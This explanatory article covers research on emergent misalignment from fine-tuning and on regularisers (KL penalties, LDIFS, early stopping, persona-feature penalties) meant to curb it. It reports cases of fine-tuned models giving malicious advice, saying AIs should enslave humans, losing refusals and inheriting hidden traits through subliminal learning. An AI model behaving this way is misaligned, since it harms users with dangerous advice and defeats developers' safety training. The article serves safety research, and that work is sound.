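# Regularisation that targets misalignment rather than general drift during fine-tuning

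## How can fine-tuning make a model misaligned, and what does a regulariser do about it?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, specific dataset. Developers use it to adapt a general chat model to a field such as law or medicine, and several let customers fine-tune models through an API. Researchers were surprised to find that training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on subjects the dataset never covers. Some of these changes are harmful. For example, the model may stop refusing dangerous requests, or give malicious advice in response to ordinary questions. Researchers call such a model misaligned.

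A regulariser is an extra term in the training loss, or a constraint on training, that discourages some kinds of solution. The usual regulariser discourages drift, meaning any change from the original model, good or bad. This protects the model's existing behaviour but can also interfere with what the fine-tuning is meant to teach. A more selective regulariser would discourage only the misalignment and allow the intended change. Whether anyone can build one depends on how fine-tuning causes misalignment and whether a training program can distinguish the harmful part of the change from the rest.

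### The training loss and LoRA

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning supplies pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired reply $y$. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to each token of the reply, takes the negative logarithm, and adds up the results:

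$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the reply before token $t$. This quantity is the cross-entropy loss. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, so unexpected tokens dominate the sum. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Often only the reply counts towards the loss. For example, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark study by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), masks out the system prompt, the user's text and all earlier turns.

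The fine-tuning loss has no term for prompts outside the dataset. Two models that predict the training replies equally well get the same loss, even if one still behaves well on other prompts and the other has become harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) considers a dataset with no harmful content and no examples of refusal. The loss on this dataset also does not reward the model for continuing to refuse.

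Many experiments in this field use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and trains two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$. The layer then computes with $W_0 + BA$. The rank $r$ is small; for a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank of 16 leaves 131,072 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the original model. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

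LoRA suits regularisers well because it avoids keeping a second model in memory. Most regularisers need a reference model, a frozen copy of the original, to measure drift against. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) points out that with LoRA, one can get the reference model's outputs by switching the adapter off and running the model again.

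### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* article that extends their February 2025 preprint, reports the best-known case of harm that spreads beyond the training task. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the reply contained only code with a security hole and no warning. On held-out tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

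The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user mentioned being bored, it suggested looking for expired medicines, and when asked for some philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions of this kind, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

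Betley and colleagues ran control experiments to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce similar behaviour, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. In the most informative control, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the user had openly asked for vulnerabilities, for example to teach a class. The broad misalignment did not appear. The researchers infer that the assistant's apparent intent in the training data matters, as well as the content of its replies.

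The educational control is encouraging for regulariser design because it shows that a model can learn the vulnerable code without becoming malicious. The comparison is imperfect, though, since a model that writes insecure code on request has learned something different from one that inserts it without telling the user. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran both fine-tunes on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Insecure code led to 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and educational code to 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the expected order. A finer measurement at the first training step did show insecure code pushing the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly. At that scale, intent seems to have an effect, but one too weak to show in what the model writes.

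Two simple remedies, stopping training early and training very few weights, do not work. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model every ten steps and found that the secure and insecure versions diverged on the coding task before step 40 and on misalignment only afterwards. But performance on the coding task kept improving after that point, so stopping there gives up part of the skill. Follow-up work has produced emergent misalignment by training very few weights, using a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible.

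### How researchers score misalignment

A second language model, GPT-4o, scores the answers using two prompts given in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. With the first prompt, it rates how well an answer accords with human values, from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100 (totally aligned). With the second, it rates coherence on the same numerical range, judging whether the answer makes sense regardless of harm. Each score is the average of all the numbers the judge might have output, weighted by their probabilities. The analysis excludes answers with a coherence score below 50 and counts the remaining answers as misaligned if their alignment score is below 30.

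The coherence score is needed because a damaged model can produce garbled text that a judge would rate as harmful. It matters even more in tests of regularisers, because an overly strong penalty could reduce the number of harmful answers by making the model incoherent. Incoherent answers are left out of the count, so the misalignment rate alone would not reveal this damage.

The rate also depends on the questions. Nadaf notes that the 20% figure for insecure code comes from eight selected questions, and that Betley and colleagues found 6% on a pre-registered set of 48. Domingues and colleagues add that the choice of judge and thresholds changes the result, though most studies, including theirs, keep the cut-offs of 30 and 50. They also distinguish narrow behaviour from emergent misalignment, as any test of a regulariser must. If a model trained on bad medical advice gives more bad medical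 advice, that is narrow behaviour, because the model was directly trained to do it. Misalignment is emergent only when both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training domain.

### Harmful data, harmless data and inherited traits

Insecure code is an example of narrow harmful data, where every reply teaches something bad and the effect spreads surprisingly far beyond the subject of the training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which are easier for a reviewer to spot. Data that is only partly bad can also cause misalignment. In a health dataset of 6,000 examples, some misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were incorrect, while code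 needed 75%.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using ordinary datasets. After 200 steps on Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions and answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began to explain how to rob a bank, but it still refused after the same amount of training on school maths problems. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of the LoRA runs on the seven main models, while the maths problems weakened them in only one of the seven models.

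Lost refusals and emergent misalignment are separate failures. Betley and colleagues compared them and found that models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests don't show the same broad misalignment. A regulariser that prevents one failure may therefore not prevent the other.

A model can also acquire a trait from a teacher, another model whose outputs it is trained on. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10% of the student's answers were then misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the controls.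 They call this effect subliminal learning, and it requires the teacher and student to have the same base model or closely matched ones.

A careful reader of the training data could catch much of the bad medical advice, but would find nothing wrong with Alpaca or a list of numbers. Filtering the data is therefore an incomplete defence, which is a large part of the case for intervening in the training itself.

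### The penalty term

In its standard form a regulariser adds one term to the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(\theta, \theta_0)$$

The penalty $R$ measures something undesirable about the current weights $\theta$, usually by comparison with the weights $\theta_0$ of the reference model. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts in the total loss. Suppose some change to the weights would lower the task loss by 0.2 and raise the penalty by 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty adds only 0.05, so the change lowers the total loss, but at $\lambda = 1$ it adds the full 0.5 and the total loss rises. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, and with a very large $\lambda$ the penalty outweighs the task loss.

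$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $R$ determines which changes it penalises. The most common choice for $R$, the KL penalty, compares the output probabilities of the trained model and the reference model. As Kaczér and colleagues observe, it does not distinguish between types of behaviour that changed. Raising $\lambda$ therefore increases the penalty on both harmful and useful changes, so targeting the harmful ones requires a different $R$.

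One could also fine-tune without a penalty and repair the model afterwards. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it briefly on secure code. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, at 0.5%. Because this repair takes so little training, any regulariser has to compete with it. But by the end of the repair, the model trained on secure code was also less likely to write insecure code, so the repair had begun to remove the narrow behaviour along with the broad misalignment. This is a drawback when the developer wants to keep the narrow behaviour. Some of the broader misaligned behaviours had also not returned to their starting level after 180 steps.

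### Activations, directions and features

The penalty $R$ can use anything a program can compute from the model, including its internal states. For every token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 48 layers, and each vector has 5,120 entries. Later methods mostly use vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its contribution.

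Some traits vary along a direction in this space. Kaczér and colleagues describe a common recipe for finding one. The model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one instructing it to be evil and the other to be helpful. The researchers keep the questions on which both prompts had the intended effect, average the activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one to get a vector $v$. The dot product $h \cdot \hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one, measures how far an activation $h$ extends along the direction. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations steers the model towards the trait. Replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$ removes the trait's component and leaves the rest unchanged. Several directions together form a subspace, and the same operations apply to it.

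A direction in a model's activations can separate two kinds of text without the model using it. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads activations, on each original model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, the probe kept a median of only 38% of its original separation in the models with weakened refusals, against 87% in the others. A penalty that protected the activations at the end of the request would therefore have had almost nothing to correct.

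The recipe with two system prompts requires the researcher to name the trait in advance. Sparse autoencoders relax that requirement. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each dictionary item $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is its strength on a given token. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. People can often interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

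Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer to find out what changes inside the model when it becomes misaligned. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then tested each of the top 1,000 by adding the feature's direction to the activations and checking whether the answers turned malicious while no more than 10% of them became incoherent. Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest, which they call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and several others relate to sarcasm.

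Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed the misalignment. This is causal evidence, but it comes from models whose training was already over. The feature also gave early warning, since its activation rose when only 5% of the training data were bad and the judged misalignment was still zero.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them nasty, during its original training on a huge body of text. When the fine-tuning data consist of bad advice, strengthening a nasty character makes every one of those replies more probable and so lowers the loss. The model also picks up that character's other habits, which the loss does not measure.

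If this is right, the harmful part of the change can be identified, and a penalty could in principle target it. But that penalty would have to cover several features, because different datasets activate different mixtures of the ten features, which have different effects. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more factual falsehoods. Those came from other features, such as the one for sarcasm and satire. A penalty on the toxic persona alone could therefore stop a model from recommending crimes but leave it misinforming its users.

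## Why do general penalties on drift also hold back useful learning?

A general penalty can measure drift in the model's weights, in its activations (as a method called LDIFS does) or in its output probabilities (as the KL penalty does). Developers can also limit drift without a penalty, by stopping training early or taking smaller training steps. Several of these methods reduce misalignment considerably, but they often also reduce what the model learns from the task.

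### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution $P$ differs from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_z P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and large when $P$ gives a high probability to something to which $Q$ gives very little. In fine-tuning, $P$ holds the trained model's probabilities for the next token, $Q$ holds the reference model's, and $z$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. Adding the divergence at each position in the training replies gives this loss:

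$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Both models read only the task data. The penalty therefore never measures how the trained model would answer an unrelated question, and it can prevent broad misalignment only indirectly, by restricting how the model changes on the training examples. (One variant, tested in *Selective Generalization*, computes the penalty on separate alignment data instead.)

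Suppose the reference model gives some token a probability of 0.01, and fine-tuning raises it to 0.9 while the other tokens shrink in proportion. The divergence at that position is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.8 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The token could be the correct answer to a sum or part of a dangerous piece of medical advice. The cost is 3.8 nats in both cases, because the formula contains only probabilities.

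This indifference doesn't by itself stop a model from learning. The same change lowers the cross-entropy loss by 4.5, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty adds back only 0.38. The total loss for this token is lowest when its probability is about 0.996, so the model should still learn it almost perfectly. With $\lambda = 1$, that probability falls to 0.28.

The best probability also depends on how unlikely the token was under the reference model. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it is about 0.69 for a token that started at one in a million, and about 0.48 for one that started at one in a billion. If an answer needs several such tokens in a row, the model will rarely get all of them right. A KL penalty in this form is therefore most restrictive when the training data contradict something to which the reference model assigns very high probability.

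These figures assume the order of the two distributions shown above, which *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also uses. With the reference model first, the penalty for the change from 0.01 to 0.9 is about 2.2 nats, and the best probability at $\lambda = 0.1$ is about 0.91 however unlikely the token was. The effective $\lambda$ also depends on whether the program sums or averages each term. If it averages the cross-entropy over a 20-token reply but sums the KL terms, a nominal $\lambda$ of 0.1 acts like 2. Kaczér and colleagues, who ran the main test of this penalty against emergent misalignment, don't specify the order or whether they sum or average the terms, so their $\lambda$ values are hard to compare with anyone else's.

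### Broad and narrow misalignment under the KL penalty

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets and repeated the core experiments on the 32-billion-parameter version. One dataset was the insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiment. The other three contained bad legal, medical and security advice that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written for an earlier study. The flaws in this advice were easy to miss at a glance. Each run was one pass over 5,400 examples with rank-32 LoRA. They measured broad misalignment on 24 open-ended questions and narrow behaviour on 30 held-out questions from the training domain. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, with the usual cut-offs.

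In this design, a good regulariser should let the model learn the narrow behaviour, even though that behaviour is harmful. Bad medical advice stands in for whatever a customer might want to teach the model, so if the regulariser prevents it, that counts as a failure to learn.

The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each cell shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the general questions, followed by the percentage on held-out questions from the training domain.

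| Training data | No penalty | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 / 51.60 | 0.54 / 50.23 | 0.38 / 25.69 | 0.04 / 7.46 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 / 22.73 | 18.38 / 19.57 | 2.96 / 9.20 | 0.04 / 0.63 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 / 51.73 | 10.25 / 52.53 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 0.00 / 6.60 |
| Security advice | 26.25 / 16.83 | 13.79 / 15.13 | 2.04 / 6.57 | 0.08 / 3.50 |

On the medical data, the setting the researchers chose, $\lambda = 0.1$, cut broad misalignment from 19.75% to 1.58% but narrow misalignment only from 51.7% to 35.8%. The penalty was thus more selective than one would expect from its formula. But at the same setting, the legal and security models lost about 60% of their narrow behaviour, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ nearly all the narrow behaviour disappeared along with the broad misalignment.

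On insecure code, the easiest case, $\lambda = 0.03$ removed 87% of the broad misalignment and kept 97% of the narrow behaviour, although the rate of broad misalignment was only 4% to begin with. None of the five values tested, from 0.01 to 1.0, did as well on the other three datasets. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little.

The penalty achieved these reductions without damaging the model's language. On the medical data, the share of incoherent answers fell from 11.2% to 0.5% on general questions and from 32.1% to 3.5% on medical questions. Misalignment fell in the larger model too. With $\lambda = 0.1$, its broad misalignment after medical training fell from 35.4% to 2.5%, and its narrow misalignment from 64.3% to 37.7%.

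### Harmless tasks under the KL penalty

Kaczér and colleagues also tested the penalty on tasks a customer could legitimately want to teach. They built a synthetic arithmetic task, OpSwap, to vary how far the model must depart from what it already knows. Tier 0 uses ordinary arithmetic. In tier 1, the plus sign means multiplication and the multiplication sign means addition, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Tier 2 also swaps the minus and division signs, and tier 3 gives all four signs new meanings in a cycle.

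Without a penalty, the fine-tuned model gave exactly the right answer 30.0% of the time on tier 1, 34.3% on tier 2 and 37.7% on tier 3. With the KL penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as the model before any fine-tuning. But the penalised model did better on ordinary arithmetic, scoring 48.2% against the unpenalised model's 37.0%.

The cause of this complete failure is uncertain. The single-token calculation with a starting probability of 0.01 would not predict it. The original model presumably gives 6 a very high probability as the answer to 4 + 2, so it may give the new answer a tiny one, and the penalty would then hold that answer back. A difference in how the program sums the two parts of the loss could also have made the penalty much stronger than its nominal value.

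The KL penalty did not hold back learning on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language that rarely appears in post-training data. The original model scored zero on exact matches. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 41.6% and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.6%, though the researchers warn that the difference between the two may not be significant. The correct answers are phrases taken from the passage, so part of the improvement over the original model may come from learning to reply with a short phrase. That contradicts much less of the model's existing knowledge than learning new rules of arithmetic does.

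A third test used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 school maths problems and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a set format. Without a penalty, accuracy on 100 held-out problems rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. It reached 87.7% with a KL coefficient of 0.1, 78.3% with 0.3 and 61.3% with 1.0, averaged over three runs. The gain shrank gradually as the penalty increased, and it disappeared entirely at the strongest setting.

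A company that offers fine-tuning through an API does not know what kind of task a customer will bring. Kaczér and colleagues argue that a default KL penalty could disappoint customers with unusual datasets, and that providers are therefore unlikely to adopt it. They suggest changing the penalty to explicitly target misalignment.

### LDIFS

LDIFS penalises changes in the model's activations. Mukhoti and colleagues introduced it in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (2023), a study of image models. In the version for language models that Kaczér and colleagues tested, the loss is

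$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \lVert \mathbf{h}_\theta - \mathbf{h}_{\theta_0} \rVert_2^2$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}_\theta$ joins the trained model's residual-stream activations at every fifth layer and every token, and $\mathbf{h}_{\theta_0}$ does the same for the reference model. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Like KL, it does not depend on the content of the change. An activation shift of a given length adds the same penalty whether its direction makes the model malicious or helps it read Faroese.

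The image experiments gave some reason to expect that LDIFS would protect behaviour outside the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned a model on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, and applied LDIFS only to those images. The model's activations also stayed close to the original model's on three other datasets, including one of traffic signs. LDIFS let the weights move further than a penalty on weight distance did, but it kept the activations closer to the original than any other method in the comparison. It also significantly reduced forgetting, the loss of performance on other image tasks.

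LDIFS had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. With $\lambda = 1.0$, 20.2% of the answers to general questions were misaligned after medical training, compared with 19.75% without the penalty. Narrow misalignment stayed at 51.3%. LDIFS did not hinder the arithmetic task either. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the model scored 29.4% on tier 1 and 37.7% on tier 3, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

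Kaczér and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1.0, and the results on the medical data hardly changed. The penalty may have been too weak to affect training at any of these values. Alternatively, LDIFS may have kept the activations close to the original, and a very small change in them may be enough for misalignment. We can't tell which explanation is right from the misalignment rates, so the experiment is only weak evidence against penalising changes in activations in general.

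### Drift after ordinary fine-tuning

The KL penalty also reverses good changes. Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of four models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on harmless mathematics and programming problems. They measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, flattery of the user and willingness to accept shutdown. Across the 60 combinations of model and measure, ordinary fine-tuning changed scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, with 28 scores improving and 30 getting worse.

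The researchers then added a KL penalty to the training of two of the models and compared 112 more detailed scores with those of the original models. The average change, in either direction, shrank from 4.68 points without a penalty to 4.26 with a coefficient of 0.05, 3.80 with 0.1 and 2.29 with 0.5. The number of scores that had clearly shifted fell from 32 to 13. Individual scores did not always move steadily towards the original as the penalty increased, but overall it shrank harmful and beneficial changes alike. A developer whose fine-tuning happened to make a model more truthful would therefore lose some of that improvement by adding the penalty.

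The activations showed a similar pattern. For one model trained on mathematics, fine-tuning with the weakest penalty reduced the distance between the average activations for refusal and non-refusal to 87% of its original value. With stronger penalties, the distance was 92% of the original.

Elcock and colleagues show that KL regularisation reduced drift, but they do not report how well the regularised models performed on the mathematics and programming tasks. They found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers improved task performance and shifted the 60 scores by an average of only 1.5 points. That training also included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was just 0.005, so the training method can evidently affect drift more than the strength of the penalty does.

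Harmless data can also change the character a model presents. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training objectives on school maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity data. They measured how often the models' answers to test questions matched Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. After ordinary fine-tuning on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of maths, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers matched these traits noticeably more often. There was no statistically significant increase with a KL penalty or an objective called ORPO.

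The ORPO result says little about general penalties, because ORPO has no reference model and does not measure drift. It trains on pairs of a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. Its loss in this study was

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}} - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second term pushes the probability of the preferred reply above that of the rejected one. Vennemeyer and colleagues used safe and unsafe replies as the pairs, which gave the model direct information about which behaviour to avoid. That makes ORPO closer to a targeted method, though it still had a cost. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, the ORPO model solved 60.0% of the problems, against 73.5% for inoculation prompting, which inserts requests for bad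 behaviour into the training prompts.

The KL result is better evidence, but the coefficient was only 0.001, a hundred times smaller than in the main experiments by Kaczér and colleagues. The formula in the paper also subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward drift if taken literally. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since the text describes a constraint on drift. The penalised model also improved less at the task than the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

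A stable personality also did not make the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. After maths training, jailbreaks succeeded on average 11.5% of the time against the KL-regularised models and 8.5% against the ordinarily fine-tuned ones. KL had the highest rate of all six objectives on that dataset, though the objectives differed little on the other three. A penalty on drift can therefore keep one aspect of behaviour steady while another gets worse.

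### Early stopping and smaller steps

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a KL penalty that weakens as training proceeds, which is meant to keep a student model from picking up its teacher's hidden traits while it still learns the task. This schedule loosens the restraint later in training, but the penalty still does not distinguish useful changes from harmful ones.

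Early stopping does not limit change at first, then blocks all further change. It can separate useful learning from misalignment only if the useful learning comes first. Betley and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter model lost part of the coding skill when they stopped training before misalignment appeared. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) measured this loss across a much wider range of models and viewed early stopping more favourably.

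Researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, separately on insecure code and on secure code, and tested them at intervals during about 40 training steps. In each test, the models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They counted a model as misaligned if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their runs, and three others did so in one.

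For each of the seven misaligned runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last checkpoint with no significant misalignment and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill the model had learned by then. The average was 93%. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 87% and 75% in the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill in one run and all of it in the other by step 8.

With bad medical advice, by contrast, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of the task learning. Early stopping could not prevent this in any of them while keeping 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that reckless advice about patients is much closer to the subject of their alignment test than insecure code is. Some of what they count as misalignment on this dataset may therefore be the narrow behaviour itself. Either way, early stopping cannot separate wanted from unwanted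 behaviour when a model learns both together.

Whether a model learns the skill before it loses truthfulness can vary even on the same dataset. After training on insecure code, 13 runs showed a significant loss of truthfulness on a standard set of questions. Early stopping avoided this loss in 11 runs and kept an average of 99% of the coding skill. In the other two, the model had learned 6% of the skill or none by the last truthful checkpoint.

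The favourable results on code also depend on how the researchers identified a safe checkpoint. Finding no statistically significant misalignment in 720 completions does not rule out a small increase. They used the same test to choose the checkpoint and to declare it safe, which favours checkpoints that did well by chance. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, so some of the misalignment was probably already present at that checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better, deteriorating about as much as its secure-code counterpart.

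Customers who fine-tune through an API often cannot save intermediate checkpoints, but they may be able to lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the gap in alignment scores between the insecure and secure versions fell from 2.38 points to 0.56. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better setting may exist.

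Early stopping looks less promising for the drift that follows harmless training. Elcock and colleagues found that much of this drift can appear while the model is still learning the task. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, its score for following instructions had dropped by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint they tested and by 11.8 points at the end of training.

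## What would a penalty aimed at misalignment have to do?

Kaczér and colleagues judge a defence against emergent misalignment by four criteria. It should prevent broad misalignment, allow narrow misalignment, let the model learn harmless tasks well, and keep its answers coherent. A company that fine-tunes models for customers also needs a method that works on data it has not seen, keeps working through long training, and costs little.

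### The requirements

Lost refusals and emergent misalignment can occur separately, so a penalty can lower the score on one set of questions without preventing broad misalignment. A developer therefore has to decide which kinds of harm the penalty should cover and then test each of them.

The penalty must still let the model learn harmless tasks, even when they require large changes. Arithmetic with swapped signs is a hard test. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) uses an easier one for a penalty designed to stop a student model from inheriting its teacher's hidden traits. The students learn to write number sequences that a copy of the same model produced under a different system prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept its accuracy above 99% under the penalty, but the researchers measured this on the training examples, and the student hardly had to change to learn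 them.

A penalty should at least leave the model as coherent as ordinary fine-tuning would, though ordinary fine-tuning can itself do a lot of damage to coherence. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad security advice without any penalty, it gave incoherent answers to 43.7% of held-out security questions.

Nobody knows the customers' data in advance, so a fair test withholds the test dataset while researchers design the defence. Kaczér and colleagues did this for a method that uses misaligned models to select extra training examples. When they tested it on insecure code, they used misaligned models trained on the medical, legal and security datasets.

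Long training is a harder test of a penalty than a single pass through the data. If becoming malicious still lowers the task loss, every further step pushes the model that way, and the penalty blocks only the features, directions or layers it covers. The suppressed behaviour can then return through others, which is called rerouting. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) saw misalignment return over several passes even though they strongly penalised the features that had caused it.

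Penalties differ in how much computing they add. Kaczér and colleagues call the overhead of a KL penalty negligible. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a penalty on one internal direction raised training time from one GPU-hour to about four for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 15 to about 20 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Finding the direction and the right layers took about two more GPU-hours.

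Early stopping and a lower learning rate take almost no effort to apply, so a targeted penalty is most valuable where they fail, as early stopping did when Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on bad medical advice.

### Should harmful narrow behaviour survive?

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also require models to retain harmful narrow behaviour, a criterion they call "intentionally stringent". Their models must keep giving bad financial advice while behaving well everywhere else.

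Removing the broad misalignment while keeping the narrow behaviour makes sense as a product goal only in special cases, such as a model that writes vulnerable code for a security class. It is more convincing as a test of selectivity, because the same training replies teach the narrow behaviour and cause the broad misalignment. A penalty that passes this test can't have worked just by slowing all learning down. If the narrow behaviour disappears too, slower learning remains a possible explanation.

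A penalty that fails this test may still allow harmless learning. Bad medical advice and general malice may rely on some of the same internal features, so a penalty on malice could suppress both without affecting arithmetic. Kaczér and colleagues found something like this with preventive steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training. On three of their four harmful datasets, steering preserved less narrow misalignment than the KL penalty did. But when they swapped the meanings of the plus and multiplication signs, the model trained with steering still learned the task, scoring 34.9%, while the KL penalty prevented the model from learning it. Researchers therefore also need to test harmless tasks.

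### A two-dimensional example

A toy model shows what targeting can gain and how it can go wrong. Suppose fine-tuning can change a model in only two ways, and write the change as $\Delta = (\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$. The first number is progress on the task and the second is movement towards misalignment. The training data pull the model towards $g = (3, 1)$, with the task loss

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \Delta - g \rVert^2.$$

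Without a penalty, the model ends up at $(3, 1)$, having learned the task and become misaligned.

A uniform penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the loss. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives $\Delta = g/(1+\lambda)$, which is $(0.3, 0.1)$ for $\lambda = 9$. The penalty reduces both the misalignment and the learning by 90%.

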